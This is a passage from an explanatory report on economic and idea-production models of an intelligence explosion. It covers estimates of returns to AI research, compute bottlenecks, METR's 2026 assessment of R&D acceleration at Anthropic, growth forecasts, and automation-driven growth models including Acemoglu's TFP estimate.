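- **λ** (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises the rate of progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) shows how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. Now suppose AI does all the research. If the company has a fixed amount of computing power C for running AI researchers, it can run C × A of them, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice the work. Putting S = C × A into the equation gives

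growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times the level of technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table shows what happens if β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, which is close to the historical pace.

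| λ | r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time until progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −7% | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | +7% | 5 years |
| 1 | 2 | +41% | 14 months |

An r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But at an r of 1.2 growth accelerates slowly, and software has to become about a thousand times more efficient before its rate of improvement doubles.

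An r below 1 also permits a great deal of progress. Suppose λ is 0.4, and replacing people with AI almost immediately multiplies research effort by ten. Progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, then slows by 7% with each doubling of software efficiency. By the time it is back to its starting speed, AI software is 10,000 times more efficient. A burst of rapid progress could therefore occur whether r is above or below 1, and we could not tell which from seeing one begin.

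### Estimates of r

If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The formula uses continuous growth rates, which are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, so r is 1.07.

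Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Several areas of AI software |
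| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

Most of the ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown. The data are also poor. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but the efficiency of running models only from April 2024 to November 2025.

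Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. Adjusted for better hardware, the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, and the remaining gain amounts to only 9% a year. If that were the right measure of progress with fixed computing power, r would be about 0.1, too low for AI progress to explode.

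### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The equation so far includes only the thinking involved in research, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas. These tests use computing power, and adding more AI researchers does not provide more of it.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research labour and computing power. When σ is above 1, cleverer planning can largely make up for fewer tests. When it is below 1, scarce computing power limits total research output. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the amount of useful research with computing power fixed.

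Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case if computing power stays fixed. In the notation used above, with γ (gamma) as the weight of computing power in research:

| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, so r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get *easier* to find |

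They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards computing power, then computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

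When they measured computing power in raw units, σ was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to wages leads a company to use about six times as much computing per researcher. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

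The results conflict because calculations became cheaper while experiments on the largest models became more expensive. Those models grew so fast that the price of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. That shift suggests that computing can substitute for researchers if its price is measured per calculation, which fell, but that it has no good replacement if its price is measured per experiment, which rose.

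Neither figure is very reliable. The researchers had no direct data on computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, which is a serious problem because the researchers were trying to estimate how companies vary that number. The higher figure is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. In one check, a different method reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

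The main disagreement is about how much small experiments reveal about large models. If researchers can reliably use a test a thousandth of the size to predict how an idea will work in a huge model, a company can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But AI researchers that kept getting better at learning from small tests would steadily loosen the limit, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates could not capture that effect because they are based on human researchers.

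A middle position also makes an explosion considerably harder. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses an equation in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so σ is exactly 1. If computing power is fixed, the estimates of r above then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, rather than 1. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models barely exceeds 1.8, and the other central estimates do not. This higher threshold applies only to an explosion driven by software alone. Companies are still buying more chips, and AI might eventually speed up chip design and manufacture too, though far more slowly than it can rewrite code.

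### More copies or better researchers

In the idea production function, progress lets a company run more AI researchers but doesn't make them cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli worries that the function may instead overestimate progress, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of them could, making existing AI cheaper to run will not be enough for AI research to accelerate itself.

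Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. Research needs all its tasks, so whatever people still have to do limits the whole. If L is the amount of research people could do alone and α is the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research above

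L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less computing power for each.

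Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After Tadepalli removes the part of this trend that came from more computing power, the returns to capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns to efficiency, as given above, are 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

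Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It also leaves out AI that judges which ideas to pursue better than any person does, which could make an explosion more likely. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

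### How long each improvement takes

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that improvements feed back continuously. Ord objects that real improvements arrive in steps, because someone has to design, train and test the next system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first step takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they all fit into four years. If every step takes at least a week, infinitely many steps cannot fit into a finite period, however large the improvement at each step. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, and Ord considers this more likely.

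A minimum generation time removes the infinity from the equations but does little to weaken forecasts of very rapid change. Suppose each step in this example doubles AI's abilities and takes at least three months. The steps then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. After three and a half years, AI's abilities double four times a year, a 16-fold annual improvement. Ord expects something like this, with progress climbing from a human pace to a much faster machine pace before it levels off at some limit.

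Ord's analysis makes those forecasts harder to test. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on its whole future path, so measurements over a few years cannot settle the question. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next looks explosive, but it would never reach infinity at a finite date if that pattern continued. The analysis also gives regulators a concrete question to ask AI companies, which is how long their generations take.

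### The acceleration at Anthropic

Until late 2026, researchers had to rely on models and old data. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main finding, as Lorica summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

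The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate.

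Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz points out that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding largely on trust, although it matters more than any other for judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

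Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. METR (2026) reviewed the August report and found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

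A doubled pace implies that AI has made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before, because progress also depends on computing power for training. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

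If these figures are right, they support both sides. AI has greatly increased the effective amount of research labour in a short time, as those who predict an explosion expected. But a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress, which is what we would expect if computing power were limited and new ideas were getting harder to find.

Some of the acceleration credited to AI may come from increased computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%. In Greenblatt's equation, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up if labour and computing power rise by the same factor, and 55% of 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training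 does not rule this out, because experiments use a separate supply of computing power. But the correction depends on Tadepalli's inference, based on Anthropic's incentives, that the company spent more on computing power for experiments.

Controlled experiments could separate these causes, and METR has piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain, but the pilot tested a single task with a clear measure of success, and choosing which problem to work on may be much harder to speed up.

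Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) divides the company's work on its models into 378 categories and weights them by staff time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge their contribution.

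The 26% figure is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in labour. In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do 26% of research tasks, and nothing else, would raise research output at most 2.2-fold. Either Claude also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, tasks can replace one another more easily than Tadepalli assumes, or the tenfold figure is too high. Probably all three are true to some extent.

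Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than public estimates had typically suggested. This makes a software-driven explosion more plausible, because progress has depended less on ever-larger training runs than many outsiders thought. It also weakens the idea that each useful experiment must become rapidly more expensive. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and even if ideas drive progress, the number of chips may limit how fast researchers can test them.

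### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its authors all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

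Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than the AI Futures Project does. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That probability is much lower than the AI Futures Project's, even though it allows a year longer, but Erdil still takes seriously the possibility of an explosion within about two years. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different milestone from replacing AI researchers, is 2040.

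The short forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding. Cotra writes that if it does, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. After labour has risen perhaps tenfold, a further fourfold rise seems possible, but a rise that came from automating the easiest tasks may be difficult to repeat with the tasks that remain.

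Forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a reason to take the AI Futures Project's dates seriously, though the main evidence for them is one partly redacted assessment of one company. The acceleration so far is also consistent with an r below 1, in which case progress would surge as AI takes over from people and then slow down. Most estimates of r are close to 1 before accounting for experiments, so they do not justify confidence that progress will keep accelerating.

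## How automation produces explosive growth in economic models

Growth models can produce explosive growth even if AI never speeds up AI research. In most models that do, growth explodes because machines replace workers. The Solow model, the standard account of growth that economists have taught since the 1950s, helps explain why. In it, production requires both machines and workers.

### Why investment alone runs out

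Output in the Solow model follows the formula from the first section, where A is total factor productivity (TFP) and not, as in the last section, the efficiency of AI software:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

A second equation describes investment. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

growth of K = s × (Y/K) − d.

So the growth of capital depends on Y/K, the output per unit of capital. With a fixed number of workers and fixed technology, diminishing returns make Y/K fall as capital accumulates. If α is 0.4, doubling capital raises output by only 32%, so Y/K drops by 34%.

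Suppose people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and annual output is a third of the capital stock. Capital then grows by 3.3% a year at first. Growth stops when annual output is only a fifth of the capital stock, because replacing worn-out capital then takes all the savings. By then the economy has 2.3 times as much capital but only 41% more output.

Better technology can keep growth going. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−α), which is more than g because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. At an α of 0.4, 1% annual technological progress produces 1.7% growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe Joseph Zeira's model, in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. Automating 90% of tasks would then turn the same 1% progress into 10% growth. This assumes that automated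 tasks can substitute fairly well for the others. Jones and Tonetti find that when they can't, partial automation speeds up growth very slowly.

### When machines replace workers

Now suppose machines can do every job. Investment then adds workers as well as equipment, so each unit of capital produces as much as the last. The formula becomes

Y = A × K,

which economists call the AK model. Here A is simply output per unit of capital, and it no longer falls as capital accumulates. Growth is therefore

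growth of Y = s × A − d.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0% | 5% |
| 1/3 | 3 years | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 year | 20% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 8–9 months | 30% | 65% |

Full automation makes growth from investment sustainable, but not necessarily fast. If a fully automated economy saves 25% of its output and has an output-to-capital ratio of one third, roughly that of rich economies today, it grows by only 3.3% a year. At the same saving rate, growth reaches 20% only if machines produce output worth their own cost within a year. In a technical note, Coefficient Giving similarly warns that reinvesting output in machines makes a large takeoff possible but does not alone determine its size, which also depends on the investment rate, depreciation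 and scarce resources.

Automation could also change how much people save. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) points out that automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who currently save more. But owners could respond to high returns by saving less, or most of the machines could belong to retired people who want to spend their wealth.

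Many of the models that Davidson reviewed produce explosive growth even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds 1. This means that enough capital can replace any worker, though the amount may be very large. Output per unit of capital then falls for a while but levels off above zero.

A well-known weakness of the AK model is that growth stays constant only if doubling capital *exactly* doubles output. If output slightly more than doubles, growth accelerates towards infinity, and if it slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades. Robert Solow wrote that to expect exact doubling, "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy". He was criticising AK models as explanations of past growth, but the same problem arises here.

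A fixed input can take a long time to slow growth, however. Suppose land accounts for 5% of production and cannot increase, so output rises with K^0.95. An economy that starts out growing 20% a year would still be growing 10% a year after its capital had increased 27,000-fold. An interviewee in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* doubts that growth models work so far outside historical experience, where simplifications that used to be harmless may start to matter. Exactly constant returns is one such simplification, but small departures from it would not prevent an explosion. Other assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of energy and materials at today's prices, may matter more.

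### How cheap the machines must be

Output per unit of capital in an automated economy may differ from today's, because an automated economy has to build robots to do the work that people now do alongside capital. Trammell and Korinek give a model in which firms can buy either ordinary equipment or robots that do a worker's job. We can use this model with round numbers to calculate how cheap the robots have to be.

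Suppose output per worker is $150,000, each worker uses $450,000 of equipment, and wages take 60% of output. Equipment then earns 13.3% a year before depreciation. A robot that saves a $90,000 wage earns the same return if it costs $675,000, so firms start buying robots once the price falls below that. If technology otherwise stays the same, people save 25% and 5% of capital wears out each year, long-run growth depends on the robot's price as follows:

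| Price of a robot that replaces one worker | Long-run output per unit of capital | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| $675,000 | 0.13 | Growth stops |
| $343,000 | 0.2 | 0% |
| $147,000 | 1/3 | 3.3% |
| $23,500 | 1 | 20% |
| $13,400 | 1.4 | 30% |

At the price where robots first become profitable, they cannot sustain any growth, because the economy's savings would not cover their wear and tear. For 30% growth, they have to be about 50 times cheaper. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a robot that worked around the clock would put in the hours of about four people and could still cost around $56,000. Software that does office work might cost far less. But the table shows that AI could be capable of every job without the economy growing by 30% a year.

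### Adding technological progress

Technology would not stay the same, and in the AK model every improvement raises the growth rate itself. Aghion and colleagues give the growth rate when A rises by g each year:

growth of Y = g + s × A − d.

If A starts at one third and improves by 2% a year, the economy initially grows 5.3% a year. After 35 years, A has doubled and growth is nearly 14%. After about 70 years, growth passes 30%. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them the next. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

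A fixed supply of land turns the first kind of explosion back into steady growth. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at less than 5%. With a 5% share, full automation of production raises long-run growth from about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times that rate, so progress of 1% a year would eventually produce 20% growth. If output per unit of capital starts at one third, with the same saving and depreciation as before, growth takes about 110 years to reach even 12%, so the long-run rate in a growth model is a poor guide to the next few decades.

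Hyperbolic growth requires a second feedback, from output to technology. According to Davidson, this feedback is powerful because any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the level of technology as well more than doubles it. Growth therefore tends to accelerate when output can buy more of every input. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which builds on Davidson's study, says that AI "could rekindle" these increasing returns.

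In an AK economy where machines do the research, the growth rate of technology rises with its level. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put returns to research (r, from the last section) at about one third for the whole economy, so research effort must grow three times as fast as technology. When the level of technology, A, is 1, the number of machines grows by 20% a year, which supports technological progress of 6.7% a year. Once A has doubled, the number of machines grows by 45% a year, which supports progress of 15%. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek show that this happens for any r above zero.

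Explosive growth may not require formal research. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that growth becomes explosive if technology rises with any positive power of output, for instance because a larger economy produces more data for training machines. Suppose doubling output improves technology by 7%. In an AK economy, doubling the capital then multiplies output by 2.16 instead of 2, and this small surplus is enough for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. That date could be far off, since a weak feedback can take a very long time to matter.

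### Automating research but not production

AI might take over research long before it can cook, build houses or care for the sick. If production still depends on workers, explosive growth depends much more on the second feedback.

Aghion and colleagues and Trammell and Korinek reach essentially the same condition. Let ξ (xi) be the exponent on capital in research, so that the growth rate of A is proportional to K^ξ × A^(−β). In production, output is proportional to A × K^α. Because capital grows along with output, K ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

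growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β),

so growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. If machines do all the research, this reduces to a simple rule: *the share of output that goes to inputs we cannot multiply must be smaller than r*.

| Estimate of r | Evidence, as Trammell and Korinek report it | Largest share for inputs we cannot multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Research across the whole economy | 33% |
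| 3/5 | The same, without the decline in researchers' average ability as more people enter research | 60% |
| Above 1 | AI software | No limit |
| 5 | Computer chips | No limit |

Labour now receives about 60% of output. If r is one third, automating research alone would therefore not cause explosive growth. Automating production too would cause it, because only land's 5% share would remain, well below the limit. If r is 3/5, today's economy is almost exactly on the borderline. If r exceeds 1, automating research is enough even if production still requires workers.

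The rule assumes that production follows the Solow formula, in which machines and workers have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under that assumption, growth can explode without full automation, as in one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, where machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, an explosion requires either that machines do all of them or that r exceeds 1.

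If automating research doesn't cause explosive growth, its permanent effect can be small. With an r of one third and population growth of 1% a year, automation raises long-run growth in technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and this capacity has been doubling every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might produce the robots needed to automate production.

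*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects research in different sectors, so that better software helps to improve chips and other technologies, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work elsewhere makes output reach infinity within six years. Automating that 5% can have such a large effect because returns to research in software and chips seem far higher than in the economy as a whole. The result therefore depends heavily on estimates of those returns, and the software estimates are uncertain enough to fall on either side of 1.

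In some theories of growth, research cannot produce an explosion. If experiments must be done in sequence, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a maximum rate. Profits may also set a limit. A company invests in an invention because it expects to earn money before a rival produces something better, and if inventions arrived every week, few companies would pay for them. Aghion and colleagues have a model in which AI slows growth by making inventions obsolete too quickly. This is a serious objection to an explosion driven by private research, but governments could pay for research that companies would not, and the objection does not rule out growth from machines building more machines.

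### Which results need superintelligence

Very few of these results mention intelligence. They require machines that can do certain jobs at a certain cost.

| What happens | Condition | Growth | Ability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over production; technology is fixed | Machines quickly produce their own cost | Constant, possibly very fast | Human level in every job |
| Machines take over production; technology improves steadily | No essential input is fixed | Type I explosion | Human level in every job |
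| Machines take over research only | r above 1 | Hyperbolic | Human level in research |
| Machines take over both | Share of fixed inputs below r | Hyperbolic | Human level in every job |
| AI makes itself superintelligent, then improves physical technology | Self-improvement accelerates, and physical technology has no ceiling | Hyperbolic | Superintelligence |

A single system that could do every job at a human level might count as superintelligent under some of the definitions in the second section. But the models work equally well with thousands of different machines, each no better at its job than the person it replaces.

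Only in the last row does superintelligence come first. Aghion and colleagues include this case because, as they note, futurists usually expect an intelligence explosion to come before the economic one. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. If C is productivity at cognitive tasks and P is productivity at physical tasks, then

dC/dt = C^(1+ω) and dP/dt = C^γ × F(K, L).

If ω (omega) is above zero, C reaches infinity at a finite date. That alone may do little for output, because an economy with infinitely good designs but unchanged factories can produce only a limited amount. The explosion spreads to the economy if γ (gamma) is also above zero, which means that smarter AI speeds up innovation in physical work. Aghion and colleagues qualify this example by noting that the laws of nature might set a maximum for P, which even infinite intelligence could not exceed.

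So in these models, superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for explosive growth. We cannot learn from the equations whether people could build cheap, fully capable robots without superintelligence.

### Where greater ability would matter

Superintelligence would most obviously contribute by speeding up technological progress. In the AK example that took about 70 years to pass 30% growth, A improved by 2% a year. If AI scientists raised that to 10%, growth would pass 30% in less than 12 years.

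Better researchers could also change how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek mention that large AI systems might consider combinations of ideas too big for a human brain, and might duplicate less work than many separate people working on one problem. Aghion and colleagues add that an AI could master far more existing knowledge than a scientist can in one career. But if good ideas are running out, better researchers wouldn't change how many are left to find. And some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so even millions of brilliant researchers might have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it.

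Some of this is possible with abilities within the human range. The higher estimate of r in the table above, 3/5 instead of 1/3, comes from assuming that researchers' average ability does not fall as their numbers grow. Copying an AI as good as the best living scientists would keep that average from falling.

Cheaper machines are a second route, and perhaps the more important one for growth over the next few decades. Growth of 30% becomes possible when robots cost a fiftieth of the price at which firms would first find them profitable. Human engineers have cut the cost of some technologies by that much, but it usually took decades. A superintelligent engineer might do it sooner, unless most of the cost lies in motors, metals and electricity rather than design.

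Superintelligence might also do things that no human can, such as designing a material no chemist would have thought of. Growth models handle such abilities awkwardly because they count labour in units of human work and usually start from a list of tasks people already do. A new ability therefore appears only as a rise in A or as a new product. Its value could be enormous, but no condition for an explosion in these models requires such an ability. Trammell and Korinek also point out that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so once machines have all of them, they can do any new job a person could do.

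### Full automation without superintelligence

Someone could reject the concept of superintelligence and still accept every equation in this section except the two that describe self-improving AI. But they would lose the main reason to expect automation to be fast and cheap.

Trammell and Korinek show that full automation could also arrive without a rapid advance in AI. In the robot example, suppose a machine that can replace any worker already exists but costs $2 million, about three times what firms would pay for it. If wages rise by 2% a year and the machine's price stays the same, buying it becomes profitable after about 55 years. Growth would then speed up gradually as technology improved and robots made up more of the workforce. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, even if there is no sign in today's data that it is close.

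This claim is weaker than most forecasts of explosive growth. It gives no date, and it assumes that such a machine is possible at some price and that nothing else becomes scarce in the meantime. But calling superintelligence incoherent does not refute it. A critic would have to argue that some essential work will always need people, that the machines will stay too expensive, or that land, energy or another fixed input will limit output.

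## How forecasts turn assumptions about AI into growth figures

To produce a forecast, a growth model needs numbers, mainly for how much of today's work AI will do, how soon firms will use it, and how much cheaper the work will become. Forecasters disagree about these inputs at least as much as about the equations, and some of the best-known growth figures follow almost directly from one or two of these inputs.

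### Acemoglu's multiplication

The lowest of the well-known forecasts relies on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. Under this theorem, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from small improvements equals the sum of the cost savings on each task, weighted by that task's share of output. If haircuts were 1% of output and a new tool made them 10% cheaper, TFP would rise by 0.1%.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, applies this theorem to AI. Cunningham lists three inputs:

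- AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
- Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks.
- On each of them, AI will cut labour costs by 27%.

Because the last figure covers only labour costs, Acemoglu also multiplies by labour's share of costs, about 57%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071.

So TFP rises by 0.71% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that an easy task, such as transcribing audio, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, while diagnosing a patient's cough has neither.

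The same kind of multiplication can give a much larger answer. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy. That gives a gain of 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's. The two forecasts use similar figures for how much AI helps with a given task. Their results differ because Acemoglu expects AI to take over 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while Baily and colleagues apply their gain to all cognitive work.

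Acemoglu's ten-year limit of 20% now looks too low, though some of his other inputs are less clearly outdated. The 20% comes from ratings that researchers made in 2023, when language models were far weaker. By late 2025, according to Korinek and colleagues, workers were already making significant use of Claude on tasks that make up about 14% of all work. That figure leaves out other AI models and counts assistance half as much as automation.

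The 23% figure is even more dated. It comes from a study of whether building a computer vision system for each task would be profitable. A firm can now use one general-purpose language model for thousands of tasks without building anything. But low costs do not guarantee rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people were using AI about 10% of the time on the tasks it could affect, so use had not yet passed Acemoglu's figure.

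The 27% saving has held up best. Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 26–36%, based on workplace trials and leading firms. Acemoglu's caution about hard tasks also remains reasonable, though the case for it is weaker now that AI has matched professional forecasters, whose work depends heavily on context. But forecasters' questions eventually have definite answers, unlike many of the problems that managers and nurses face.

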